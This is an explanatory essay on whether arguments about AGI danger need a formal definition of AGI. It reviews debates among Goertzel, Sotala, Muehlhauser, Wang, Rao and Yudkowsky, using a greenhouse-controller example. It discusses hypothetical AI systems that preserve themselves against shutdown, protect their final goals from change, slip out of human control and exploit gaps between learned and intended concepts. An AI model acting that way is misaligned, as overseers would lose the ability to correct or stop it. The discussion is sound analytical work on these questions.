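# Defining AGI before reasoning about its goals: what a formal definition would have to specify

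## What was the complaint, and what was it aimed at?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine competent across many domains, whereas most software handles one. Researchers have proposed several ways to make this loose description more precise. From about 2001, a group of writers argued that an AGI would by default endanger people because its goals would not be compatible with human interests. They called an AI with compatible goals Friendly, often capitalized, and any other AI unfriendly. Some of their readers complained that nobody had defined the system under discussion. These readers said the writers had instead imagined a creature with a will of its own, and that conclusions about such a creature might not apply to any machine that anyone could build.

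One commenter stated the complaint most plainly, in the discussion under a 2012 online draft. The comment makes sense only if the reader knows the argument it was aimed at, which relies on a few technical terms.

### The terms, in a greenhouse

A computer that runs a greenhouse is an *agent*, a system that acts. It opens vents, runs a pump and switches lamps. Its *environment* is whatever responds to those actions, including the plants, the electricity supply and the grower. Its *policy* is the rule that maps its history of observations, such as thermometer readings and camera images, to its next action. "Open the vents above 28 degrees" is a very simple policy.

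Now suppose the grower puts a scale under the picking crate and has the computer learn by trial and error to make the daily reading as high as possible. The reading is a *reward*, a number the agent receives from its environment and learns to accumulate. A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for the outcomes the agent prefers. It might assign 2 to a season that ends with two tonnes of tomatoes and 1 to a season that ends with one. Reward and utility can differ, since a brick in the crate raises the reward without raising the utility.

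Growing tomatoes is this agent's *final goal*, which it pursues for its own sake. Keeping the pump working is an *instrumental goal*, which it pursues because pumps help it grow tomatoes. A second computer that grows orchids also benefits from a working pump and electricity, and it can't grow orchids if somebody switches it off. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that a wide range of very different final goals lead to some of the same instrumental goals, including continued existence. The worry concerns a system that can reason about the grower and the power company as well as about plants, and that picks its actions by their consequences. Nobody would expect the 28-degree rule to resist being switched off.

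### An argument that its critics could not find

The research institute most closely associated with that worry was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit. Ben Goertzel, who was building his own AGI software, had held the title of Director of Research there for a time and was still an adviser. The institute had also helped to fund his open-source project OpenCog in 2008. In October 2010, after commenters told him that building an AGI without a proof of Friendliness was as good as killing everyone, he replied at length in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010). He defined the "Scary Idea" as the belief that progress toward advanced AGI without a provably non-dangerous design will very probably bring an involuntary end to the human race. He agreed that AGI carried serious risks and could at worst wipe out humanity. He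 objected to "very probably", and said he had found no clear logical argument for it, although he had at least skimmed everything that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, had written on the subject.

So he assembled an argument himself, from things he had heard people around the institute say:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
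2. Human value is complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values is likely to drift into something with little respect for them.
3. Once AGIs reach a certain level of intelligence, a "hard takeoff", in which they improve themselves very rapidly, is fairly likely, and humans will have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff from any design that is not provably Friendly will very probably produce a system that does not respect humans' right to exist.

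Goertzel thought the conclusion followed from the premises. He found the first premise reasonably plausible but was not convinced of it. He rejected the second because human values have changed throughout history and already take many forms. He thought the third, a hard takeoff, was possible, but very unlikely before some system had plainly shown the general intelligence of a very intelligent human. He declined to give a probability for the fourth because he suspected that it depended on many features of the AGI that researchers would identify only by experimenting with early systems. This is close to the later complaint that one cannot say how likely a machine is to turn out badly without knowing what it is like, though he did not use the word "definition" there.

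In *Ben Goertzel*, a thread about the essay on the LessWrong forum, one reader on the other side thought he had misplaced the problem in the second point of his reconstruction. The reader argued that the main difficulty comes before any drift, because implementing a roughly human value system is hard in the first place and most AGI programmers underestimate how hard. The institute's side went on to develop this version of the argument.

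The institute itself also gave some support to the complaint about missing arguments. Its director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft of *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique published in 2012, and replied that its complaints were either correct or "incorrect but not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing". He was conceding that outsiders could not find parts of the institute's case written clearly enough to check, though not that its conclusion was wrong.

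### Sotala's eight premises

In January 2012 Muehlhauser and Goertzel began a written debate in which each defined intelligence, though not AGI. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Goertzel called intelligence "achieving complex goals in complex environments", and Muehlhauser preferred "efficient cross-domain optimization". Both kept the choice of goal separate from the ability to achieve it. Goertzel gave the example of a system that reshapes every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse, which would count as intelligent under his definition even though he found the goal stupid. These definitions give a standard for judging performance, but they do not specify how the machine represents its goal, how it chooses an action, or whether it would keep pursuing the goal after its builders changed their minds.

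Goertzel also repeated his complaint, and added that the argument about random minds was irrelevant because nobody proposed to build one. His own plan was a mind with a Friendly-looking goal system and a roughly human-like architecture, but more inclined than humans are to choose its actions rationally by its goals. People would then raise it with care and integrate it into society. Kaj Sotala, who was then doing paid work for the institute, called the complaint valid and set out to show that even this mind would probably be unfriendly. Sotala (2012), in *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*, numbered his premises from zero:

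- **0.** At some point the AGI's goals and behaviour will be outside human control.
- **1.** It does not help that the AGI comes to understand what people wanted, unless the understanding guides its actions in the right way.
- **2.** To give it that kind of understanding, people need some way of defining their intentions.
- **3.** They also need to define the concepts that make up those intentions.
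- **4.** Wherever the AGI's definition of a concept differs from the human one, the AGI may exploit the difference, and the result is likely to be catastrophic.
- **5.** Common-sense concepts are complicated and leave many degrees of freedom, and most have no fully satisfactory definition.
- **6.** An AGI that seemed to learn human concepts would most likely have mislearned them, because it lacks human inductive biases, the built-in leanings that make people generalise from a few cases in similar ways.
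- **7.** The AGI's concepts are likely to be opaque, so people cannot properly verify them.

The greenhouse example shows how the steps fit together. The grower wants ripe tomatoes, so somebody has to get the concept "ripe tomato" into the machine (premises 2 and 3). The machine learns a concept from labelled photographs. This concept matches the grower's on every photograph, but it also includes red plastic balls, which none of the photographs show (5 and 6). The grower cannot discover this by inspecting the machine's internal numbers (7). If the machine only sorts fruit, the result is an occasional wrongly filled crate. If it searches for the plan that yields the most "ripe tomatoes", and buying plastic balls is cheaper than growing tomatoes, it fills the building with plastic balls (4). It may predict the grower's dismay quite accurately, but its plans still use the concept it learned,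 which the prediction does not change (1), and the grower can no longer intervene (0).

Sotala concluded that Goertzel's plan still had "a very large chance" of creating an unfriendly mind. He thought that even an AGI with a mostly correct ontology (the set of categories it uses to describe the world) might destroy humanity because of a subtle difference, such as how it defined "time". He presented this as an informal draft and said he suspected it was missing several conceptual distinctions.

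Later writers have disputed individual premises. In *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts*, Del Rivo (2024) discusses two ideas that would weaken premise 6. One is the natural abstractions hypothesis, which holds that basic features of the world lead almost all cognitive architectures to the same ontologies. The other, which Del Rivo considers partly correct, is that a system that has learned a human language has acquired the ontology in that language's concepts. Either would bring the machine's concepts closer to human ones even if it lacked human biases. Neither would rescue Goertzel's plan if premise 4 is true and differences as small as Sotala feared are enough for disaster.

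A similar dispute later arose over Premise 1. *Varieties of Doom* argues, against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 account, that AIs will probably understand what people mean by their goals before they become superintelligent. A reader replied that Bostrom had already allowed for this understanding and had located the danger elsewhere. Sotala's first premise also allows for it. Better understanding counts against the argument only if the system is built so that its understanding guides what it does.

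### The comment and its two demands

A commenter on the draft, writing "with my theoretical computer scientist hat on", found it fuzzy. Numbered premises lead a computer scientist to expect a formalisation, but the commenter found informal discussion with numbered paragraphs. The AGI in it was "such a magical anthropomorphic creature". The remedy for this part of the complaint was an opening chapter that defines an AGI as a system with certain stated properties, so that the rest of the draft could build on that definition.

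Such a chapter would let a reader test each premise by asking whether a system with only the listed properties would exploit a difference between two concepts. Without the list, a premise can rest on an unstated assumption that the machine has whatever further ability the step requires, and the reader has no basis for objecting.

The commenter's second demand was for a formal account of the human side of the problem. Sotala's argument depends on translating human concepts, desires and intentions into something a machine can run. Computer scientists know a lot about formal specification, but their work starts once somebody has said precisely what the program should do. The commenter recognized that no formal account of that earlier step could be given, citing Alan Perlis's epigram that one can't get from the informal to the formal by formal means. The draft went straight to particular ways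 in which particular concepts might go wrong inside particular designs. Without a general account of the translation, those examples seemed rather groundless to the commenter.

The commenter conceded having no good answer to either problem, regarded the two together as a big part of the Friendly AI endeavour, and did not think one paper could deal with them. The commenter warned that a reader trained in computer science would take the draft for speculation about an ill-defined concept, but did not call Sotala's conclusion false. The commenter also suggested a precursor article on how an AGI project could get from informal wishes to a formal design at all.

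The two demands are less alike than the comment makes them look. Anyone can meet the first by stipulation: write down some properties, call whatever has them an AGI, and see what follows. The definition may turn out to be uninteresting, but nothing prevents it. Stipulation won't meet the second, because a formal account of human intentions has to be right about humans. A later post on the blog xuenay shows how far one attempt got. It describes a 2011 proposal by Dewey for a machine that is uncertain which utility function it ought to have. In symbols, if the machine gives weight $w_i$ to the candidate utility function $U_i$, it chooses the action

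$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_i w_i \, \mathbb{E}[U_i \mid a],$$

where $\mathbb{E}[U_i \mid a]$ is the average value of $U_i$ that it expects after action $a$. A greenhouse computer might put 0.7 on "the grower wants weight" and 0.3 on "the grower wants flavour", and pick the plan with the best weighted score. The formula is exact. But, as the post points out, it provides no criterion by which the designers or the machine could judge whether a candidate is correct, and that criterion is what the commenter was asking for.

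*Fundamentally Fuzzy Concepts Can't Have Crisp Definitions* suggests, with stated low confidence, that "human values" may have no crisp mathematical definition, and that a definition that works in one setting may fail in another. Goertzel made a similar point in 2010. He called Friendliness nebulous and doubted that anyone could reduce it to a mathematically precise goal that a safety proof could use. He took this as a reason to give up on provable safety and learn from early systems instead. Sotala used much the same observation as the fifth premise of an argument for expecting disaster. But it also weakens a rigorous version of that argument, because without an exact statement of the human concept, nobody can prove that a machine's version differs from it in a way that matters.

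### Does the argument need a utility function?

Another exchange in the same discussion showed how much a missing definition can hide. XiXiDu, who was criticizing the draft to help Sotala improve it, objected that Sotala had assumed "a very special kind of AGI design", one with a rigid, hardcoded utility function. Sotala replied that he was not assuming anything about how the AGI makes decisions, or was at least trying not to. He said it could have a formal utility function, a more human-like set of conflicting instincts, or almost any other reasonable design, and he asked what had given the opposite impression.

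Someone replied to him that nothing else made sense. The replier knew of no AGI designs to which the words "friendly" and "unfriendly" could apply, except those that decide by a utility function. In their view, a system that merely executes behaviours is a hardcoded tool, and a system with malleable goals is just unpredictable.

Sotala takes the argument to cover a very wide class of machines, including the one with competing instincts. He therefore has to explain why *that* machine would push a small conceptual difference to a catastrophic extreme when some of its instincts might pull the other way. According to the reply, the argument covers only machines that decide by a utility function. Premise 4 is much easier to believe for these machines, but someone has to show that AGIs will be of this kind. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales examines a well-known attempt to show this, which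 holds that sophisticated systems will avoid being exploitable and will therefore probably maximise expected utility, the average of a utility function weighted by probability. Bales argues that this attempt fails and recommends working with several models of AGI instead of one.

Sotala's conclusion was narrower than his reply to XiXiDu. It concerned Goertzel's proposed mind, which is described as having a goal system and an unusual propensity to choose its actions rationally according to its goals. The draft therefore contained a partial specification, and the "computer scientist" comment was a little unfair to it. But the draft did not define "rationally" or "roughly human-like", and a machine that fits the description might maximise a single function or weigh many considerations against each other.

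XiXiDu had also asked why a superhuman intelligence would not work out what its makers meant and do that. Sotala replied that an AGI does not interpret its programming, because it is its programming. People who get hungry, he argued, do not first ask what evolution was trying to accomplish and then stop being hungry if the answer is unsuitable. XiXiDu still held that an AGI able to reflect on itself must above all want to act correctly, and would therefore look for the intended reading of its goal. A system could be built either way. Neither man had specified which properties of an AGI settled the matter, so each could keep using the term for a different kind of machine.

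Others in the thread disagreed just as widely over scope. One outlined an argument for danger that he wrote should work for "any reasonable definition" of AGI. Another proposed a counterexample to the draft, a system that only predicts and has no goals or means of acting. A third agreed with the commenter's complaint and went further, saying he thought none of the argument applied to messy designs such as neural networks. He gave no proof, but if he was right, this would be a serious limitation because leading AI systems are now neural networks.

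Sotala's premises rely on quite different features of a system. Premise 0 concerns a system that people can no longer control. Premise 4 concerns one that searches for ways to exploit a gap, and premises 6 and 7 concern one that learns its concepts from data and stores them in a form nobody can read. An image classifier can have the last two features without threatening anyone, and a chess program can search hard without having learned any human concepts. Sotala used "AGI" for a machine with all of these features, so it is unclear which ones his argument needed.

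## Is the AGI in these arguments imagined as a person?

The commenter who called Sotala's AGI a "magical anthropomorphic creature" did not say what was human about it. "Anthropomorphic" covers at least three assumptions, and a writer can make any one of them without the others. The first is that the AGI has *human motives*, as when a grower expects the greenhouse computer to resent working nights. The second is that it has *a single self* with stable wants, as when a grower expects the vent, pump and camera programs to follow one plan and still be following it next spring. The third is that its ability can be measured by *a human yardstick*, as when a grower asks whether the computer is as clever as a good gardener.

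Sotala's premises refer throughout to "the AGI" as one thing that has concepts, uses them to pursue goals and looks for gaps to exploit. They don't mention emotions or IQ, so the commenter's complaint makes most sense as an objection to the assumption that the AGI is a single self.

Goertzel objected to the same assumption more explicitly. In their dialogue, he and Muehlhauser disagreed about Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that advanced AIs will share certain "basic drives", such as improving themselves. Goertzel thought the argument worked only for a population of distinct AIs competing for resources, and that it might fail for what he called a mindplex, a network of minds that are less individual than human minds but have not merged into one.

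The argument also works without competition. In the thread under *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*, one participant argued that an agent with nearly any goal G has a reason to preserve itself, just as the orchid computer has a reason to stay switched on. This version still assumes that there is a single self to preserve. A mindplex might lose a member without making G any less likely to be achieved, and its members might not have a common goal.

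### Yudkowsky's warnings

The people accused of imagining AGI as a person had themselves been accusing others of this for years. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky analysed how AI psychology was likely to differ from human psychology. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2006), he explained why people find the difference hard to keep in mind.

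His explanation starts from genetics. Suppose a complex adaptation needs ten genes, and half the population carries each gene independently of the others. Only $(1/2)^{10} = 1/1024$ of the population then has the working adaptation, and each gene is of little use without the rest. So complex machinery can evolve in a sexually reproducing species only if it is practically universal. Humans therefore share one mental architecture, and they can predict each other quite well by imagining themselves in the other's place, but this isn't guaranteed to work on a machine.

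Yudkowsky also cited an experiment that Barrett and Keil published in 1996. Their subjects said they believed that God could be in several places and attend to several things at once. But they put him in one place, doing one thing after another, when they retold or answered questions about stories in which he saves people from drowning. Another group heard the same stories about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth, and made the same mistake to a lesser degree. They gave the computer a location and a single train of attention rather than emotions, which is close to the single self that Goertzel complained about. The experiment is therefore as much a reason to avoid careless talk of "the AGI" at Yudkowsky's own institute as anywhere else.

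Yudkowsky illustrates the mistake of assuming human motives with the pulp magazine cover on which a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist presumably never asked what a giant insect finds attractive. If challenged, the artist may answer that the insect will soon notice how much nicer soft skin is and re-engineer itself to like it. But an insect that likes hard shells has no reason to want that change, so the artist has again given it a human motive.

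The same reply applies to XiXiDu's claim that a reflective AGI must want above all to act correctly, and to a suggestion Goertzel made when he discussed random minds. He thought great intelligence might bring a sense of connectedness with the universe, which would count against crushing other sentient beings. He added that he was no more certain of this than of its opposite.

Comparing AI with humans also misleads by making AI look weaker than it might be. The word "intelligence" makes people think of the difference between Einstein and a village idiot. They picture a machine that is very good at chess or mathematics, and forget persuasion and long-term strategy. Yudkowsky prefers a scale from amoeba to human, on which the whole range of human ability is a small dot.

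These warnings apply to frightening predictions as well as comforting ones. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, accepts this. It rejects the idea that AIs will turn on humanity out of anger at unpaid work, because nobody has shown that they would have such emotions. It also rejects the opposite picture, in which a "mere machine" carries on with a task without knowing that people wanted something else. Yudkowsky and Soares share Sotala's worry that the system would know what its operators meant and not care.

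### Intelligence without human traits

Muehlhauser tried to avoid imagining AGI as a person by choosing a different definition. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), he and Helm pointed out that people associate "intelligence" with qualities such as carefulness and social competence. Because people like intelligence, they expect an intelligent thing to have other likeable traits. Even an AI researcher, J. Storrs Hall, had suggested that machines might be more moral than humans, partly because criminality and IQ are negatively correlated in humans. Muehlhauser and Helm replied that machine intelligence has little to do with IQ, or with the human minds and societies that might explain the correlation.

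They replaced "intelligence" with "optimization power", the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, in a wide variety of environments. A machine with a great deal of it is a "superoptimizer", which need not be honest, modest or even sentient. Muehlhauser's other phrase from the same year, "efficient cross-domain optimization", brings in cost as well. Written as a formula, it amounts to

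$$\text{intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{resources used}}.$$

Suppose two greenhouse controllers improve the tomato crop equally, but controller A uses half as much electricity as controller B. By this measure, A is twice as intelligent if electricity is the resource counted. But if B learned the job from half as much data, B ranks higher when data is counted instead. The formula can't rank systems until someone chooses which resources to count and how to trade them off. Muehlhauser and Helm themselves called even the notion of optimisation power incomplete.

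The definition removes human motives and the use of humans as a standard of measurement, but it still assumes a single self, because optimisation power belongs to an agent that has goals. Muehlhauser and Helm explicitly limited their argument to AIs whose goal system is a utility function over states of affairs, setting aside AIs based on the human mind. They also excluded systems that only maximise a reward, since such a system might tamper with the reward instead of achieving anything in the world. This is roughly the restriction that Sotala said he was trying to avoid.

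Their main illustration is less careful. They compare the superoptimizer to a "Golem Genie", which has vast power and "literalness", meaning that it recognises only precise specifications and violates what humans regard as common sense. Optimisation power does not imply literalness, just as it does not imply honesty. They argue that common sense consists of human psychological adaptations that are "not necessarily present" in an artificial mind. This shows that a literal machine is possible, but to get one they have to add literalness as a further assumption. The result can look much like the blind machine that Yudkowsky and Soares later rejected.

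### Does "the agent's preferences" bring the person back?

Almost everyone in this debate writes that an AGI "wants", "cares" or "prefers". In decision theory, a preference is only a ranking, and a system doesn't have to feel anything to have one. If it reliably picks A when it could have had B, it prefers A to B. If its rankings are consistent enough, a utility function can represent them.

Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss at length, is a good example. In 1989 the world champion Garry Kasparov declared that no machine would ever beat him, because chess took intuition and imagination. In 1996 Deep Blue sacrificed a pawn against him, which he called "a wonderful and extremely human move". It had found the move by searching through possible continuations and scoring the positions with a fairly simple rule. Kasparov won that match but lost the rematch in 1997.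 Deep Blue didn't enjoy chess or want to prove itself, but it overcame obstacles to winning as though it wanted to win.

The word "preferences" need not imply human motives, but it can easily reintroduce the assumption of a single self. When people speak of an AGI's preferences, they tend to assume that the ranking will be the same next year, that it extends to situations the system has never encountered, that all of the system's parts act on it, and that it covers what happens to the system itself. Deep Blue's ranking covered only chess positions. It didn't compare staying on with being switched off, so nobody could have deduced from its "desire" to win that it would resist a power cut.

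Goertzel doubted that a real AGI would have all of these properties. In his dialogue with Muehlhauser, he argued that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so a highly intelligent system may depend partly on implicit processes that interact with the world, and its goals might then drift. He expected it to abandon goals he considered stupid, such as turning every molecule into Mickey Mouse, but admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this. A commenter on Sotala's draft argued that a system that maximises a utility function has a reason not to let the function change, but may change it by accident if its foresight is limited.

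One reader of the dialogue thought the two camps had different machines in mind. In this reader's view, people on LessWrong automatically thought of an AGI as a computer program, while people like Goertzel deliberately thought of at least some AGIs as partly person-like, because they planned to build something like a person. The reader added that the LessWrong side assumed, without much argument, that the person-like kind would not be person-like enough to be safe. Another reader answered that thinking of an AI as human-like doesn't make it human-like. That is true, but designing it to be human-like might. Pei Wang, another AGI researcher, defines AGI by its likeness to the human mind in certain respects, and under a definition like that, comparing AGI with people is part of the subject.

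### Rao's demand for experience

In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, the essayist Venkatesh Rao goes much further. He accepts that AI carries ordinary engineering risks, as bridges and chemicals do, but considers special fears of AI nonsensical, like a fear of ghosts. He argues that these fears come from giving machines "super" versions of human traits that nobody has properly described, such as intentionality, self-awareness and general intelligence. He mainly criticizes the single self and the human yardstick.

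People misjudge intelligence when they extrapolate from one thing they can measure. They might see that a Go program looking 30 moves ahead seems more intelligent than a person looking two moves ahead, and conclude that a program looking further still must be superintelligent. Rao remarks that by this standard, a printed bus timetable arguably thinks 1,000 moves ahead. After extrapolating, people assume that sentience and intention have grown along with the measured quantity, call the result something like "AGI", and start to reason about how it would behave.

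Rao also objects to how they use the word "intention". A thermostat's intention is clear enough, since it has a set temperature and acts to reach it. Rao says that people move from this use to talk of an inscrutable godlike intelligence without explaining what the word means there. He calls this a motte-and-bailey, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

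This is the same complaint the 2012 commenter made, and it is fair, but Rao's remedy is harder to accept. He thinks that talk of super-traits makes sense only if the machine has experience, or, as philosophers put it, if there is something it is like to be the machine. He allows that if silicon replaced a salamander's neurons one by one, the resulting robot might have experience. But he thinks experience depends on a world that a mind can divide into itself and everything else. A robot with a place in the world and a body to look after might learn to make that division. Rao's examples, the language model GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2, learned from data scraped from the internet, which he thinks isn't about anything in the way that an infant's visual field is.

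Rao's account depends surprisingly little on experience. Rao allows that there may be something it is like to be AlphaGoZero, a program that only plays Go, yet nobody is afraid of it. Deep Blue pursued a win without, as far as anyone can tell, experiencing anything. Rao could answer that board games are closed worlds in which the map and the territory are the same, and that an open world requires more. But by his own description, an open world requires a model that separates the system from its surroundings and includes other minds, and an engineer could specify such a model without mentioning experience. Developers also now use models trained largely on internet text to build agents that carry out long tasks on computers, which makes it harder to infer a lack of agency from a lack of experience.

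A commenter on the essay used Rao's concession about robots against him. If embodied training could produce an AI that makes plans, revises them when they fail and invents technology, the commenter asked, did Rao believe that nobody would ever build it, that it would not want to crush humanity, or that it could not? The commenter rejected all three positions. Rao had put the chance of reaching such a system at about the chance that ghosts are real, but he had argued mainly that current models were the wrong kind of thing, which leaves open what people might build later. Another commenter largely agreed with Rao, describing the imagined AGI as a film monster that pursues goals as humans do but lacks their empathy, and added that such monsters could still be real dangers.

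### A mind picked at random

Instead of relying on human intuition, Yudkowsky describes a vast space of possible minds in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*. All of humanity is a tiny dot in this space, and two AI designs may differ more from each other than a human does from a petunia. Asking what "AIs" will do is therefore a trick question, because AIs have too little in common to form a natural class.

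People at the institute drew a further conclusion from the map. Goertzel reports that Anna Salamon, guest lecturing in his class at Rutgers University in 2010, told the students that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she said that a randomly chosen mind would have practically no chance of being Friendly. He replied that nobody was proposing to build a random mind, and she fell back on the point that some risk remained and the stakes were high.

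The size of mind space does not support Salamon's answer. Yudkowsky considers the about $2^{10^{12}}$ minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer. Each is a chance for a claim about *all* of these minds to be false and for a claim that *some* mind does something to be true, so he concludes that one should resist claims about "all minds" or "no minds". His argument implies nothing about *most* minds, because a claim about most minds, or about the odds that a mind does something, also needs a rule for how much weight to give each mind.

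A software developer in the thread under Sotala's draft asked what would happen if one took "random" literally. A computer that runs random code nearly always crashes. Most of the code that doesn't crash loops forever, and most of the rest does something very simple, such as counting. A random program is therefore neither friendly nor dangerous. The developer then considered only minds that can improve themselves without destroying themselves, and argued that the simplest goals for such a mind might forbid harm to a broadly defined self, perhaps including all life. He called this "Greenpeace by default". He did not believe this argument and meant only to show that an intuition about random minds could as easily lead to a friendly result.

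Someone offered a repair: take an AI that works and give it a random utility function. Most arrangements of the universe contain no humans, so the arrangement that scores highest probably contains none either. One can make this exact. Suppose there are $N$ possible arrangements, $H$ of them contain humans, and each arrangement gets its score independently from the same continuous distribution. Every arrangement is then equally likely to come out on top, so

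$$P(\text{the best arrangement contains humans}) = \frac{H}{N},$$

which is tiny if humans are rare among the arrangements. The result depends entirely on independent scores. The developer pointed out that somebody has to implement the utility function, and that randomly written code for one would also crash or do something simple. In any case humans would write the function, and he hoped, without much confidence, that they could do better than chance.

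All these people were talking about different probabilities. If $M$ is a class of minds, $F$ the friendly minds in it, and $\mu(m)$ the weight given to mind $m$, the probability of a friendly mind is

$$P(F \mid M, \mu) = \frac{\sum_{m \in F} \mu(m)}{\sum_{m \in M} \mu(m)}.$$

Until someone names $M$ and $\mu$, the probability is undefined. An invented example shows how much depends on the choice. Imagine 1,000 designs, each with equal weight:

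| Class of designs | Number | Friendly | Probability of a friendly one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All designs | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| Designs that work | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| Working designs that engineers would try | 8 | 4 | 50% |

The same ten friendly designs yield a 1%, 10% or 50% chance of a friendly AGI, depending on the class of designs considered. The chance also depends on how often engineers choose each design. If one of the four unfriendly designs in the last row is so cheap that engineers choose it half the time, and they otherwise choose equally among the other seven, the chance of a friendly one falls from 50% to $\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{4}{7}$, about 29%. Narrowing the class doesn't always raise the chance, because engineers might prefer eight designs that are all unfriendly.

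Goertzel's objection therefore defeats the random-mind argument as Salamon stated it, but it doesn't show that the minds people do build will be friendly. To show that, he would need to know the last row of the real table. Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter contains a better argument than the random draw. No general method can tell what an arbitrary program computes, yet engineers build chips that multiply correctly because they choose designs they understand. Likewise, a civil engineer only has to design one bridge that will carry 30 tons, not predict whether an arbitrary structure will. AI researchers who pile up working algorithms without understanding the combined system have no such grounds for calling it friendly. This argument depends on how little the builders understand, and on whether their testing favours friendly systems or only systems that look friendly in tests, rather than on minds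 being drawn at random.

The institute's own people did not claim to know how possible minds are distributed. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), held after the institute had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one speaker mentioned AIs that would lead to even worse outcomes than a machine that turns everything into paperclips. The speaker thought people could learn how such AIs are distributed around Friendly ones in mind design space only by doing Friendly AI research.

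## Do conclusions about an AGI's goals change with the definition?

Some conclusions about an AGI's goals do change with the definition. In April 2012, Muehlhauser and Pei Wang started from different definitions of intelligence and reached opposite views on whether a machine would keep the goals its builders gave it. In 2021, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued that the usual case for AI as a threat to human survival works only if "intelligence" changes its meaning between one premise and the next. The definitions matter in both disputes, but less than the disputants thought. Much of the disagreement comes from assumptions about how a machine stores, checks and revises its goals, which aren't part of the definitions.

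### Wang's machine

In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012), Wang, who edited the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, said that by AGI he meant computer systems that follow roughly the same principles as the human mind. He defined intelligence as the ability to adapt to the environment with insufficient knowledge and resources, a condition usually shortened to AIKR (the A stands for "assumption"). By this definition, a greenhouse computer that looks up the right response to every possible temperature in a table is not intelligent, however well the plants grow. A computer that meets an unfamiliar mildew while several other jobs are waiting, makes a reasonable guess and learns from the result is intelligent to some degree. It needn't behave like a person, because its body, initial motivation and experience may be very different.

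Wang concluded that the goals of such a machine will change with its experience. His online book, *A General Theory of Intelligence*, explains how this happens in NARS, the reasoning system he was building. Somebody gives NARS its *original* goals, and it uses its beliefs to produce *derivative* goals from them. If it has goal A and believes that B leads to A, it may adopt B as a goal.

Suppose the greenhouse computer's original goal is a good tomato crop. It believes that bumblebees pollinate the flowers, so it adopts the goal of keeping a bumblebee colony healthy. A year later the grower installs a device that shakes the pollen loose. The bees are now unnecessary, and they may reduce the crop because too many visits damage the flowers. In an ordinary program, a subroutine stops when the routine that called it stops, but NARS processes a derived goal independently of the goal it came from.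 A computer that handles goals this way might therefore go on looking after the bees.

Wang calls this "goal alienation" and gives two reasons to expect it. A system with limited memory and time can't efficiently keep track of where all its goals came from. And a system with limited knowledge can't be sure that a derived goal has become useless, since other goals may need it or the old need may return. He credits the same process with much of what people admire in themselves, such as playing music for its own sake, and argues that banning it would amount to banning intelligence.

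NARS pursues only some of the goals it derives. It keeps a "desire-value" for each event, which measures how desirable the event is given all the goals considered so far, and it acts only when that value is high. The goals that dominate at a given moment can differ from the original ones. In *Motivation Management in AGI Systems*, a conference paper from later in 2012, Wang recommended giving an AGI several separately specified goals, some of them vague and only partly achievable.

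To fix the machine's goals, a designer would therefore also have to control its experience, which Wang considered practically impossible. He concluded that a friendly AI would be mainly a product of education. He compared requiring researchers to design a safe AI to requiring parents to give birth only to babies who would never become criminals. Even a good education would not guarantee safety, because a well-meaning system can still do harm out of ignorance when it meets something new.

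### Muehlhauser's machine

Muehlhauser used a definition from *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, which he had written with Anna Salamon. For that paper, they defined intelligence as an agent's capacity to use resources efficiently to optimise the world according to its preferences. An AGI is then a system that matches or exceeds humans at this in virtually all domains of interest.

He agreed with Wang that a machine's instrumental goals would change with experience, but he expected advanced machines to protect their final goals. He relied on *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), which argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its current final goals if it still has them in the future, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to them. Bostrom calls this "goal-content integrity". He applies the argument only to final goals and expects an intelligent agent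 to revise its subgoals routinely.

Muehlhauser thought this made a capable machine more predictable. If its only final goal is to play through *Super Mario Bros.* within 30 minutes, people can be fairly confident that it will, even if they can't foresee its moves. But nobody knew how to give a machine the goals people want it to have, so he wanted more research on choosing and specifying those goals before anyone built an AGI. Wang, in contrast, expected to learn how to educate AGIs mostly by working with "baby" ones.

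| | Wang | Muehlhauser |
|---|---|---|
| **Intelligence** | Adapting with too little knowledge and too few resources | Using resources efficiently to satisfy preferences |
| **Derived goals** | Change with experience and may outlive their purpose | Change with experience but continue to serve the final goal |
| **The builders' goal** | May lose its influence | Stays, if it is the final goal, because the machine has reason to protect it |
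| **Main route to safety** | Educate the machine | Specify the right goal in advance |

### Where the two arguments part

Both machines start to look after bees because they want tomatoes. The difference appears when bees no longer help. One can measure the usefulness of the bee goal B to the tomato goal A at time $t$ by how much it raises the machine's estimate of its chance of success:

$$V_t(B) = P_t(A \mid B) - P_t(A \mid \text{not } B).$$

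In the first year, the computer might estimate the probability of a good crop at 0.9 with the bees and 0.3 without them, so $V_t(B) = 0.6$. After the grower installs the shaking device, the estimates might be 0.85 with the bees and 0.9 without them, so $V_t(B) = -0.05$. Muehlhauser's machine then gets rid of the bees. In Wang's machine, the bee goal has its own weight, which can stay high after $V_t(B)$ falls below zero.

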